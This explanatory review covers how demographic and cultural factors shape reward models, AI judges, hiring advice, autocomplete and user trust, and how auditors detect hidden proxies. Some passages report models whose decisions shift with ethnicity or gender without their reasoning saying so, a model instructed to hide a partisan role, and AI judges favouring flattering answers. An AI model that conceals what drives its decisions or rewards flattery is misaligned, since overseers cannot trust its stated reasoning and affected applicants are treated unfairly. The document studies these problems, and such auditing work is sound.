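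The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of raters' backgrounds depends on the task. Groups should differ most when a choice rests on a norm they don't share or when the content directly concerns one of them. Judging whether a post is racist meets both conditions. Everyday advice also depends on norms, but people in England and the United States share many of them. Raters from a wider range of countries might disagree more about the manager's fear or the blunt feedback in the worked example.

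A rater's background should matter least when the rater can check the answer. Two people who disagree about abortion should still agree on whether a program runs, provided both can read the code. Background can still affect how raters judge factual answers. PRISM's participants agreed that accuracy was important, but a rater who can't verify a claim about tax law has to judge it by how convincing it sounds, so jargon or a familiar style of English can influence the choice.

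### Opinions and dialect in reward models

Few developers publish who their raters were, so researchers often test the finished reward model instead. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 questions from US opinion surveys. The models scored every available answer to each question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, as though the model were a population answering the survey. She compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using

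alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / maximum distance).

A value of 1 means the two sets of percentages are identical. Alignment with people in general varied mostly by model. On questions from PRISM, for example, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 for all respondents together. But the order of the groups in the survey data, from most to least closely matched, was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

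The consistent order suggests a shared bias inherited from raters, but some of it could come from the way alignment is calculated. Suppose a reward model gives both answers to every yes-or-no question the same score, so its percentages are always 50–50. A group that splits 55–45 then has an alignment of 0.95, while a group that splits 90–10 has an alignment of 0.60. The model would therefore seem to favour divided groups over groups with strong shared views.

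Elle also instructed the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group. The effects were small, and most models matched the group's opinions better without the instruction. Naming a user's group in the prompt is therefore unlikely to undo the averaging in the worked example.

Unlike opinion surveys, experiments on dialect can hold the content of an answer fixed. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 requests from a benchmark that pairs a better answer with a worse one for each request. They used rule-based software to convert the requests and answers into African American English, then checked how often 17 reward models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for every model, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

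Some of the new mistakes affected safety. When a user asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly ranked the answer that refused above the one that supplied a number, but it reversed that ranking when the same exchange was in African American English.

All 17 models also gave higher scores to the standard version of an answer than to the converted one, even when the request was in African American English. Training on such scores would make a chatbot more likely to reply in standard English, whichever dialect the user writes in. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

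The experiment's main weakness is its software. Speakers of the dialect rated one of its two components 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the models may have given lower scores partly because the sentences were odd. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly tweets with no request attached, whereas reward models normally score responses to requests. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar English, and weaker evidence that they give lower scores to the dialect as people write it.

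### From image ratings to videos

Unlike the two studies above, *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) followed a preference all the way from raters to a finished product, in this case systems that generate video. Developers often tune these systems with reward models trained on people's choices between still images.

The researchers searched two public collections of raters' choices between images, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, for pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. Raters preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2 and the woman for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic.

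Next, the researchers tested the reward models on generated images of men and women in matching scenes. The request mentioned "a person", so neither gender fitted it better. CLIP, the model underlying the reward models, slightly favoured women, as did PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2.1, whose training data is not public. HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2, strongly favoured men.

Finally, they used each reward model to tune the same video generator and asked for videos of "a person" of a stated ethnicity doing 42 everyday activities. The table gives preferences in standard deviations, and a positive value means that the reward model scored images of men higher.

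| Reward model used for tuning | Its preference for men | Videos showing men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| Trained on choices that always favour men | 1.53 | 98% |
| Trained on choices that always favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence in the study because Cai and colleagues trained both reward models on the same images and reversed only which gender was preferred. The difference in the videos must therefore have come from those choices. However, the size of a reward model's preference poorly predicts its effect. HPSv2.1 was nearly neutral but moved the generator further than the model trained always to favour women. No reward model brought the share of men below 60 per cent, because the generator started at 90 per cent.

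The results for ethnicity are less consistent. White people accounted for 43 per cent of the ethnicity preferences in HPDv2, which Cai and colleagues describe as a strong preference, but that share may partly reflect how many of the images showed white people. HPSv2.0 also gave images of white people slightly lower scores than images of most other groups.

### Language models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to judge which answer is better. The model learned from text and ratings that people produced, and it can exaggerate their preferences. When Bharadwaj and colleagues presented pairs of answers in which one flattered the user, people chose the flattering answer about half the time, while three commercial models acting as judges chose it roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

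Dialect is a likely source of similar errors. All 19 models in Törnberg's experiment rated African American English as less professional than standard English, so a judge told to reward a professional tone would probably mark it down. AI judges are usually shown two answers together, which may add to the problem. When Kondapally and colleagues showed DeepSeek-V3 both versions of a tweet at once, the average gap between dialects on traits such as intelligence and politeness grew by about half. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, could be more confident about the standard English version even when it gave both the same score. The models rated traits, not answer quality, so these results don't show how often a judge would pick the wrong answer.

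The evidence on whole languages is mixed. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites four studies in which AI judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. It also describes research suggesting that judges give higher scores to text they can predict more easily, which would favour familiar languages. But *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports nearly the reverse from eight judges and reward models that scored the same content in different languages. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. For the judges that scored from 1 to 5, the difference was about 0.4 to 0.5 points. The reward models gave English the lowest scores.

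A developer can't correct for language by assuming that judges always score the less common language lower. If the developer keeps only answers that score at least 4, judges like these will accept some Hindi answers and reject the same answers in French. Ranking answers within each language would remove a constant difference between languages, but it would not help a speaker of African American English, whose answers would still be ranked against answers in standard English.

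## How do social and cultural variables reach the judgement of users and reviewers?

An AI judge's scores go to a developer, but most of a model's output goes to people who must decide what to do with it. A social or cultural variable can affect their decisions in two ways. First, a recruiter may adopt a preference hidden in a model's advice, even one they would not have had alone. Second, two people may judge the same output differently because of their backgrounds.

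### Following biased hiring advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how far people adopt a racial preference contained in hiring advice. They recruited US participants online and asked them to choose interview candidates for 16 occupations. Half were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper. After exclusions, the analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 screening decisions.

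In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three. Two candidates were White, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and membership of student and ethnic associations signalled race. The researchers matched the four qualified candidates on work history and discarded rounds in which the participant chose the unqualified one. Every remaining selection therefore had two candidates from one group and one from the other.

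The researchers simulated the AI advice to control its direction and strength. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Moderate advice favoured White candidates about as often as three real language models had in a ranking test, or reversed that preference. Severe advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table compares how often the advice favoured White candidates with how often participants chose a White majority.

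| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate, for the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, for the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

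Participants' choices were roughly even without advice or with neutral advice, and the 12-point gap between those two conditions in low-status jobs could be due to chance. With moderate advice, their choices did not differ significantly from the advice. They did not fully match the severe advice but followed it 85 to 91 per cent of the time, whichever group it favoured.

The four candidates were about equally qualified, so participants gave up little by following the advice. The experiment is strong evidence that a model's preference can settle a close decision. It doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate, because participants were never advised to.

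Participants with a low opinion of the advice could still be strongly influenced by it. When severe advice favoured the other group for high-status jobs, participants who rated the advice as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority than they were without advice. Among those who called the advice unimportant, choices shifted by only 4 points on average when severe advice matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it reversed them. They may have resisted only the kind of bias they expected. These comparisons are exploratory, and participants rated the advice after making their choices.

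Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words about status, and employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took it first chose candidates who went against the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, up to 13 per cent more often. The evidence for this gain is weak. Although the order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on job status, no comparison between individual conditions was significant. The researchers also did not report a significant change in how closely people followed the advice. Test scores did not help predict choices, so any benefit may come from thinking about race and status just before choosing.

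The participants were online volunteers whose choices did not affect real applicants, and all the candidates were men. Professional recruiters might behave differently, particularly if they had more time and could look for other candidates.

### Recruiters on a real platform

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies recruiters who can use both AI recommendations and their own searches. They work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer, where they search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can check or skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

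Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results. To measure gender balance, the researchers used the gender that candidates had previously given or inferred it from first names. They then divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, as in the four-fifths rule.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no human review | 0.699 |
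| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – found in the recruiters' own later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters produced more balanced lists than the AI did, and the lists were most balanced when recruiters checked the recommendations and then searched for themselves. Balance also seemed to improve as recruiters paid closer attention to candidates. When recruiters skipped the recommendations, the ratio was 0.687 for candidates who appeared on their screens, 0.693 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute the rise to deliberation, but the first figure depends heavily on what the search engine returned, so it doesn't measure a recruiter's hasty judgement.

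The benefit of combining people and AI is also uncertain, because recruiters chose which vacancies to use the recommendations for, often based on the industry or how hard the job looked. Another weakness of the ratio is that it compares selected candidates with everyone in the database, qualified or not, so a month with many vacancies for electricians could lower it even if recruiters were impartial. But occupational differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because recruiters contacted men at a higher rate than women in about 85 per cent of the 87 job categories the researchers examined.

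The two studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether human review corrects a biased model, but their reviewers worked under very different conditions. Participants in the experiment had to choose three of five candidates in four minutes, with race visible. Jobindex recruiters saw about 106 CVs per vacancy, contacted about 23 people and could ignore the AI entirely.

The results are also more similar than they appear. When Jobindex recruiters chose from the AI's list, their ratio was 0.791, between the AI's 0.699 and the 0.813 that recruiters reached without it. The AI's advice may have moved their choices partway toward its own, although any selection from an unbalanced list is likely to inherit some of the imbalance. The most balanced group came from the recruiters' own searches, which participants in the experiment could not do. Human review may therefore help most when reviewers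 can consider candidates the model did not suggest.

### How much control recruiters believe they have

In both studies, people could see which candidates the AI recommended. AI can also influence a decision earlier, by shaping the criteria that people apply. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who had used generative AI in hiring. Most felt they made the decisions themselves, and one described herself as "the deciding factor".

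Their descriptions of their work suggest they had less control than they thought. Several used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions or scoring rubrics, or to summarize interviews for the hiring manager. One said people very rarely went back to the full transcript. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15 per cent of applicants an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she had told the agent what to do.

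A recruiter using a rubric can reject any candidate, but the rubric has already defined a good answer. If it rewards confident self-promotion, for example, a recruiter who applies it may mark down applicants from cultures that value modesty. Model-written summaries carry a similar risk, since Nghiem and colleagues found that changing an applicant's name could alter a model's written assessment.

Recruiters' reactions to AI can also introduce preferences. Some of those interviewed no longer trusted polished applications, which they suspected AI had written, and relied more on instinct, "vibe checks" and cultural fit. One recruiter acknowledged that her own bias was "so imbued in all of our hiring". In another case, a chief executive had not wanted to hire an applicant because a colleague already knew the applicant, but she changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who then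 did well in a take-home test.

Surati and colleagues relied on 22 accounts from recruiters, which were limited to what the recruiters remembered and were willing to disclose. These accounts can show how AI might influence hiring without recruiters noticing, but not how often it changes who gets the job.

### Writing suggestions and cultural style

With autocomplete, a model's suggestion becomes part of the user's own work. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a manager for two weeks' leave. Randomly selected participants in each country received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

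GPT-4o's instructions did not mention a country. Its first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. It offered Indian suggestions once a writer had typed enough Indian context, but by then the writer had done some of the work that autocomplete was meant to save.

AI suggestions made up 53 per cent of the average Indian participant's text and 42 per cent of the average American's. They also made the two groups' writing more alike. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 is the closest possible match in meaning. A classifier identified the writer's country correctly 90.6 per cent of the time in texts written without suggestions and 83.5 per cent of the time in texts written with them. For the emails, which contained few explicit cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9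 to 60 per cent.

Some of the lost detail was religious or regional. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but also family gatherings, gifts, and "happiness and warmth". One text on biryani written without suggestions discussed the Malabar style and nutmeg, while one written with them praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". Three Indian texts written with suggestions mentioned sushi as a favourite food and none written without them did, but these numbers are too small to show that the suggestions changed anyone's preferences.

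Corrected grammar probably doesn't explain the convergence, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. But people who use the same autocomplete will tend to write more alike whatever its cultural leanings, and texts within each country also became more similar. To see which group's writing moved more, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted texts from each country with unaided texts from the other. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing (standardized effect 0.22) more than they moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing (0.12).

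This result is consistent with a Western default in the model, but Indian participants also accepted more AI text, which could account for part of the difference. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

Users still have a good reason to leave such a tool switched on, because its suggestions cut writing time by 35 per cent for Indians and 30 per cent for Americans.

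### Users' values and their ratings

People can also bring a social or cultural influence to output that contains none. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) had 529 people choose among four instant coffees or four hotels, all of which matched their stated preferences. A language model wrote an explanation for each recommendation. Depending on the condition, the explanations for the greener options left out the environment, mentioned it plainly, stressed an environmental benefit or said that other customers had chosen the product for that reason.

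Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how much principles such as preventing pollution guided their lives. Those with stronger environmental values gave higher ratings for clarity and satisfaction with their choice. With the type of explanation and participants' backgrounds held constant, each extra point on the values scale was associated with ratings 0.10 points higher for clarity and 0.14 points higher for satisfaction, both out of 7. The type of explanation had no significant effect on either rating.

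Two people three points apart in their values would therefore differ by about 0.4 points in satisfaction. Satisfaction with any type of explanation differed by at most 0.07 points from satisfaction with the version that left out the environment. If a company tested two identical versions of a product, one on committed environmentalists and the other on everyone else, the first could appear better. Assigning users to versions at random would largely remove this problem, but comparing ratings from two existing markets would not.

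The study doesn't show that environmental values caused the higher ratings. People who tend to agree with every questionnaire statement would score high on both values and ratings. But this tendency alone doesn't explain the results well, because participants with stronger values reported less difficulty in choosing, and agreeing with everything would usually raise their difficulty score.

Ratings also differed by race and age. White participants rated the explanations 0.36 points less useful than other participants did, and people aged 45 to 54 were 0.37 points less satisfied with their choice than those aged 18 to 24.

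The ratings for clarity and satisfaction also did not reflect the explanations' main effect. Participants chose a greener option 51 per cent of the time when the explanations did not mention the environment and 69 per cent of the time when the explanations stressed an environmental benefit. A developer who looked only at the clarity and satisfaction ratings would conclude that the wording made no difference.

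### Trust in AI across countries

Cultural differences in ratings are harder to isolate. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in ten countries to talk to GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes, then rate it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

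Japan was in the group with lower ratings, although the researchers had noted a theory that Japanese religious traditions, which attribute spirit to objects, might make people there more open to seeing AI as humanlike. The split between the two groups of countries emerged from the results, and most countries had only 100 participants, so it may not hold in a larger sample. GPT-4o may also have sounded more natural in some languages, and people in different countries may use rating scales differently.

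A second experiment avoided some of these problems by comparing people within the same country. The researchers randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to versions of the chatbot that differed in how humanlike they were. The most humanlike version had a name, an informal tone and varied response times, and showed warmth and interest in the user. Overall, people rated it 0.39 points more humanlike than the plainest version. The difference was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

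Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust in a chatbot with survey questions and a game played for real rewards. Making the chatbot more humanlike did not increase trust everywhere, and they report that a design that builds trust in one country may reduce it in another. A developer who tested the chatbot only on Americans could choose a design that works badly elsewhere. The country comparisons are exploratory, so they are better evidence that responses vary between countries than of what people in any one country want.

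Users' responses to AI can differ even among Western countries. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a seven-country study of trust in AI for emotional support, found that users in English-speaking countries and continental Europe responded differently to humanlike features. People who thought the AI was biased also trusted it less, but the study measured only perceived bias, which may not match the bias an audit would find. Differences within a country matter too. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) reports that trust in language models varied with users' gender and experience, with novices trusting them less than people with more AI expertise did.

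Lower trust doesn't necessarily make people harder to influence. In an experiment reported in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was foreign made them trust it less to be sincere and well-meaning, but did not significantly reduce its ability to change their opinions or their trust in how well it worked. Similarly, Wilson and colleagues saw participants follow hiring advice that they rated as poor.

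## How can designers find an influence that the model does not mention?

People who follow a model's advice can't correct for a preference they don't know about, so the designer has to find it first. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it may not reveal the preference, because a detail can shift a decision without appearing in the reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) calls this an unverbalized bias. Numerical models don't write any reasoning. Designers therefore have to test what both kinds of model do. Some tests need the model's weights and a record of each person's group, while others only require editing an input and running the model again.

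### Searching a linear model for proxies

Checking a model's inputs one at a time can miss weak proxies that become strong in combination. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, search the combinations instead. They start from a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

*ŷ* = *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₙ*x*ₙ.

A component *P* is any part of that sum:

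*P* = *α*₁*β*₁*x*₁ + … + *α*ₙ*β*ₙ*x*ₙ, with every *α* between 0 and 1.

An *α* of 1 includes everything an input contributes to the output, 0 leaves the input out, and 0.5 includes half of its contribution. If *z* is the excluded variable, each component has two scores:

association = Cov(*P*, *z*)² / (Var(*P*) × Var(*z*))

influence = Var(*P*) / Var(*ŷ*).

Association is the squared correlation between the component and the excluded variable. Influence compares the component's variation with that of the whole output. A component counts as a proxy only if both scores reach thresholds the auditor has chosen. This would rule out a postcode that reveals race but hardly affects the output, as well as a blood test that strongly affects the output but has no link to race.

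A combination of inputs can have a stronger association with *z* than any of them has alone. Suppose a model has two inputs, each equal to *z* plus its own independent noise. *z* and both noises have a variance of 1, and the model gives both inputs a weight of 1. Each input alone has an association of 0.5 with *z*, but their sum has an association of 0.67, because the shared signal adds up while the noises partly cancel.

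With many inputs, a computer searches for the most influential component whose association reaches the association threshold. The exact problem can be hard to solve, so Yeom and colleagues also give a faster version that overestimates influence. If the overestimate is below the influence threshold, the model has no proxy of that strength. If the overestimate is above it, the result may be a false alarm.

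One test of the method used a model that predicts violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs, none of which measured race directly. The excluded variable was the difference between the Black and white shares of each community's population. The input most closely linked to this variable had an association of 0.73 with it. A component made from 58 of the 90 inputs had an association of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. A designer who deleted only the most closely linked input would have left most of this proxy in place.

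Another component in the same model had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so it varied far more than the model's output did. Other inputs cancelled most of its effect, so a high influence score doesn't always mean that the component changes the final predictions by that much.

Yeom and colleagues found only weak proxies in a replica of the Strategic Subject List, a model that Chicago police used to predict who would be involved in a shooting. Gang membership was the input most closely linked to race. When they exempted it as a plausible cause of violence, every remaining component had an association below 0.033. Whether the exemption is justified depends partly on how police decide whom to record as a gang member, which their search for proxies can't assess.

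### Editing a rejected case until the model accepts it

The search works only for linear models whose weights the auditor can see. For other numerical models, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that changes rejected people's inputs until the model accepts them. A second model, trained to predict gender from the same inputs, then classifies the edited profiles. If it classifies rejected women's edited profiles as men's, the first model may be relying on proxies for gender.

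In one study, researchers removed gender and marital status from the Adult income data, tested seven standard kinds of model, and generated up to 100 edited profiles per person. A second model then classified the edited profiles by gender. With one editing method, it classified 77 to 81 per cent of the women's profiles as male, but only 7 to 10 per cent of the men's as female. Removing other sensitive columns and those closely correlated with them narrowed the gap between these rates from 67 to 40 percentage points for logistic regression, but only from 70 to 69 for a more flexible tree-based model.

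These figures show the direction of the model's influence, but not whether that influence is unjustified. Most high earners in this dataset are men, so an accepted profile may resemble a man's even if the model uses only relevant facts. The method also needs a second model that predicts gender accurately. On a German credit dataset, where that model was less accurate, the results were erratic.

### Counterfactual pairs and McNemar's test

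A designer can edit the text a language model receives, although the model has no short list of inputs to search. In a counterfactual pair, two versions of a text differ only in a cue to someone's group. The designer writes that cue into the text, so nobody's group needs to have been recorded.

Suppose a designer makes two versions of each of 1,000 job applications, one that lists fluent Spanish and one that doesn't. The model makes the same decision on both versions in 945 pairs. It accepts only the version with Spanish in 40 pairs and only the version without it in 15. Listing Spanish therefore raises the acceptance rate by (40 − 15) / 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points.

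Some of these flips may be random, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. McNemar's test uses only the 55 pairs in which the decisions differ. If Spanish had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the expected split would be 27.5 each. The test statistic is

(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 ≈ 11.4.

For a single test at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the cut-off is 3.84. But a designer who tests 50 irrelevant concepts at that level should expect two or three false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which lowers the level to 0.1 per cent and raises the cut-off to 10.83. The result narrowly exceeds this cut-off. But the statistic relies on an approximation, and an exact calculation gives a probability of 0.00102, slightly above the 0.001 limit. Because the result is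 so close to the limit, the designer should repeat the test on new applications.

The test detects only a net shift. If adding Spanish helped 40 applicants for jobs with customers abroad and hurt 40 applicants for other jobs, the statistic would be zero. A designer can check for this by running the same version of each application twice. If adding Spanish changes many more decisions than the rerun does, it is affecting decisions even though the effects cancel out.

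### Using a model to propose what to test

McNemar's test needs somebody to think of Spanish in the first place. Arcuschin and colleagues automated that step with a series of language models.

The researchers sorted the applications for a task into ten clusters by similarity and took three from each. A model used these 30 applications to list concepts that might sway a biased person, such as gender or tone, without access to the decisions of the model under test. For each concept, this model also described one edit that would strengthen the concept and one that would weaken it. Another model used these descriptions to write pairs of applications.

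A third model then checked whether each pair changed anything else that could affect the decision. This check removed 235 of 556 concepts (42 per cent). For instance, the pairs for school prestige often replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a shorter community college degree, which changes the qualification as well as the prestige.

The researchers tested the surviving concepts in stages, starting with 20 applications from each cluster and doubling the number each time. They stopped testing a concept early if the evidence was already very strong or if it had almost no chance of becoming significant. This saved about a third of the cost, and the whole project cost about $5,000.

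They also checked which concepts the model cited in its written reasoning. Before the staged tests began, they discarded any concept that the model cited as a factor in more than 30 per cent of its answers to the original applications. At each stage, they discarded any that it cited in more than 30 per cent of the pairs where its decision flipped.

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on hiring, loans and university admissions. They found 52 biases that the models did not mention, with an average shift of 3.4 percentage points.

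| Task | Who was favoured | Models | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Applicants with flawless English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Applicants who wrote formally | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
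| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

The hiring results for gender and race match what Karvonen and Marks had found by hand on the same résumés, which suggests that the automated search works. The results for Spanish, English proficiency and formal tone were new findings. Some of the 52 overlap, because the researchers separately counted different ways of signalling the same characteristic, such as changing "he" to "she" or changing the first name.

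For a third of the 52, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the shift includes zero. This is less serious than it seems, because the intervals are too wide. The researchers ignored the pairing and calculated them as though the two versions came from unrelated applicants. The search also gave fairly consistent results. In five runs of the loan task on one model, it found a gender bias every time, a bias about English or tone in four runs, and one about ethnicity in only two.

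Like Mandarin in the Singapore experiment, Spanish may have helped applicants either as a skill or as a sign of ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin in four models, using 200 applications for each combination. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. They think this points to ethnicity, but none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison also left out QwQ-32B, the only model in which they had found the original bias.

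### What written reasoning can and can't show

In one loan application, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the figure inconsistent with his job, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When the application described him as African American, the model called the same figure "a strong income level" and approved the loan. Neither explanation mentioned ethnicity, and each would seem reasonable if read alone.

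A single pair like this proves little, because the model might have given a different decision on a second run of the same application. The stronger evidence is that, across all 1,490 pairs, describing the applicant as a member of a minority raised approvals by 6 points. The model cited ethnicity in 1.7 per cent of the cases where its decision flipped.

A model's failure to mention a factor is therefore weak evidence that the factor had no effect. Each of the seven models was influenced by at least one factor that it rarely or never mentioned. Training a model to reason at length does not seem to solve the problem. On the loan task, QwQ-32B, which was trained this way, had three unverbalized biases, the same number as a conventionally trained model built on the same base. In earlier, more encouraging work, Chua and Evans found that reasoning models acknowledged artificial hints, such as a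 professor's suggested answer, 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for other models. An explicit hint may be easier for a model to report than an association it picked up from its training text.

A model's mention of a factor can also be misleading. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' backgrounds, and in one loan decision it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Under the researchers' definition, dismissing a factor counts as citing it. If a model calls race irrelevant but race still affects its decision, the search will leave that bias off the list. Grok's total of only three unverbalized biases therefore doesn't make it the fairest of the seven models. It cited race in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary answers for one concept about race in admissions, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1.

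A factor counts as hidden if the model cites it in less than 30 per cent of flipped decisions. This threshold is arbitrary, but few cases are close to it, because models tend to cite a factor either very often or hardly ever. Only 8 per cent of the citation rates for flipped decisions were between 20 and 40 per cent. The labels are a larger source of error, because the model that judged whether an answer cited a factor disagreed with human annotators on 16 of 100 examples.

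The threshold can also exclude the largest effects. When Arcuschin and colleagues applied the English-proficiency edits to hiring, flawless English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, more than three times the largest unverbalized bias. They excluded this effect because the model cited language in 79 per cent of its answers, but an employer should still want to know about it.

A model's written reasoning can still suggest what to test. If a model cites an applicant's neighbourhood, a designer can test whether changing the neighbourhood changes the decision. But the reasoning can't establish that the cited reasons drove the decision. In a separate test, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to answer political questions as a Republican and never to say so. The instruction shifted its answers by 23 points, and its reasoning never mentioned the role.

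### Different cues for the same group

Most of the gender and race edits in that search changed names, pronouns or labels. Two studies from January 2026 show that the choice of cue can change the conclusion.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. They used a name, African American English, an earlier conversation or a direct statement to signal that a user was Black or White. They then measured how much each cue changed a model's answers compared with its answers without any cue.

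Names taken from different lists had nearly identical effects, with a correlation of 0.99. For Black users, the effects of dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those of the other cues. Overall, answers to Black and White users were more alike when the same kind of cue signalled their race (0.98) than answers to users of one race were when the kind of cue differed (0.66).

The direction of the racial gap also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, and chance was unlikely to explain this. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32 per cent of the time for race and 23 per cent for gender. The majority may be wrong, so these figures measure disagreement, not error.

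The models rarely identified the user's race from indirect cues. The table shows how often two of them answered "Black" when the researchers gave them a cue that the user was Black and asked them to guess the user's race.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Name, depending on the list | 4.7 to 11.2% | 8.6 to 35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

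OLMo 2 never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. Its answers may have depended directly on the wording, without the model classifying the user.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues in seven models, using 10.5 million answers. Four of the cues were a name or a direct statement, placed either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The other two were real conversations and conversations written by a language model.

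Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between answers under different cues, much higher than the figures from Tonneau and colleagues. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Weeber and colleagues compared the answers themselves rather than their changes from a baseline. A frightening symptom will lead to advice to see a doctor under almost any cue, and that alone makes the answers similar.

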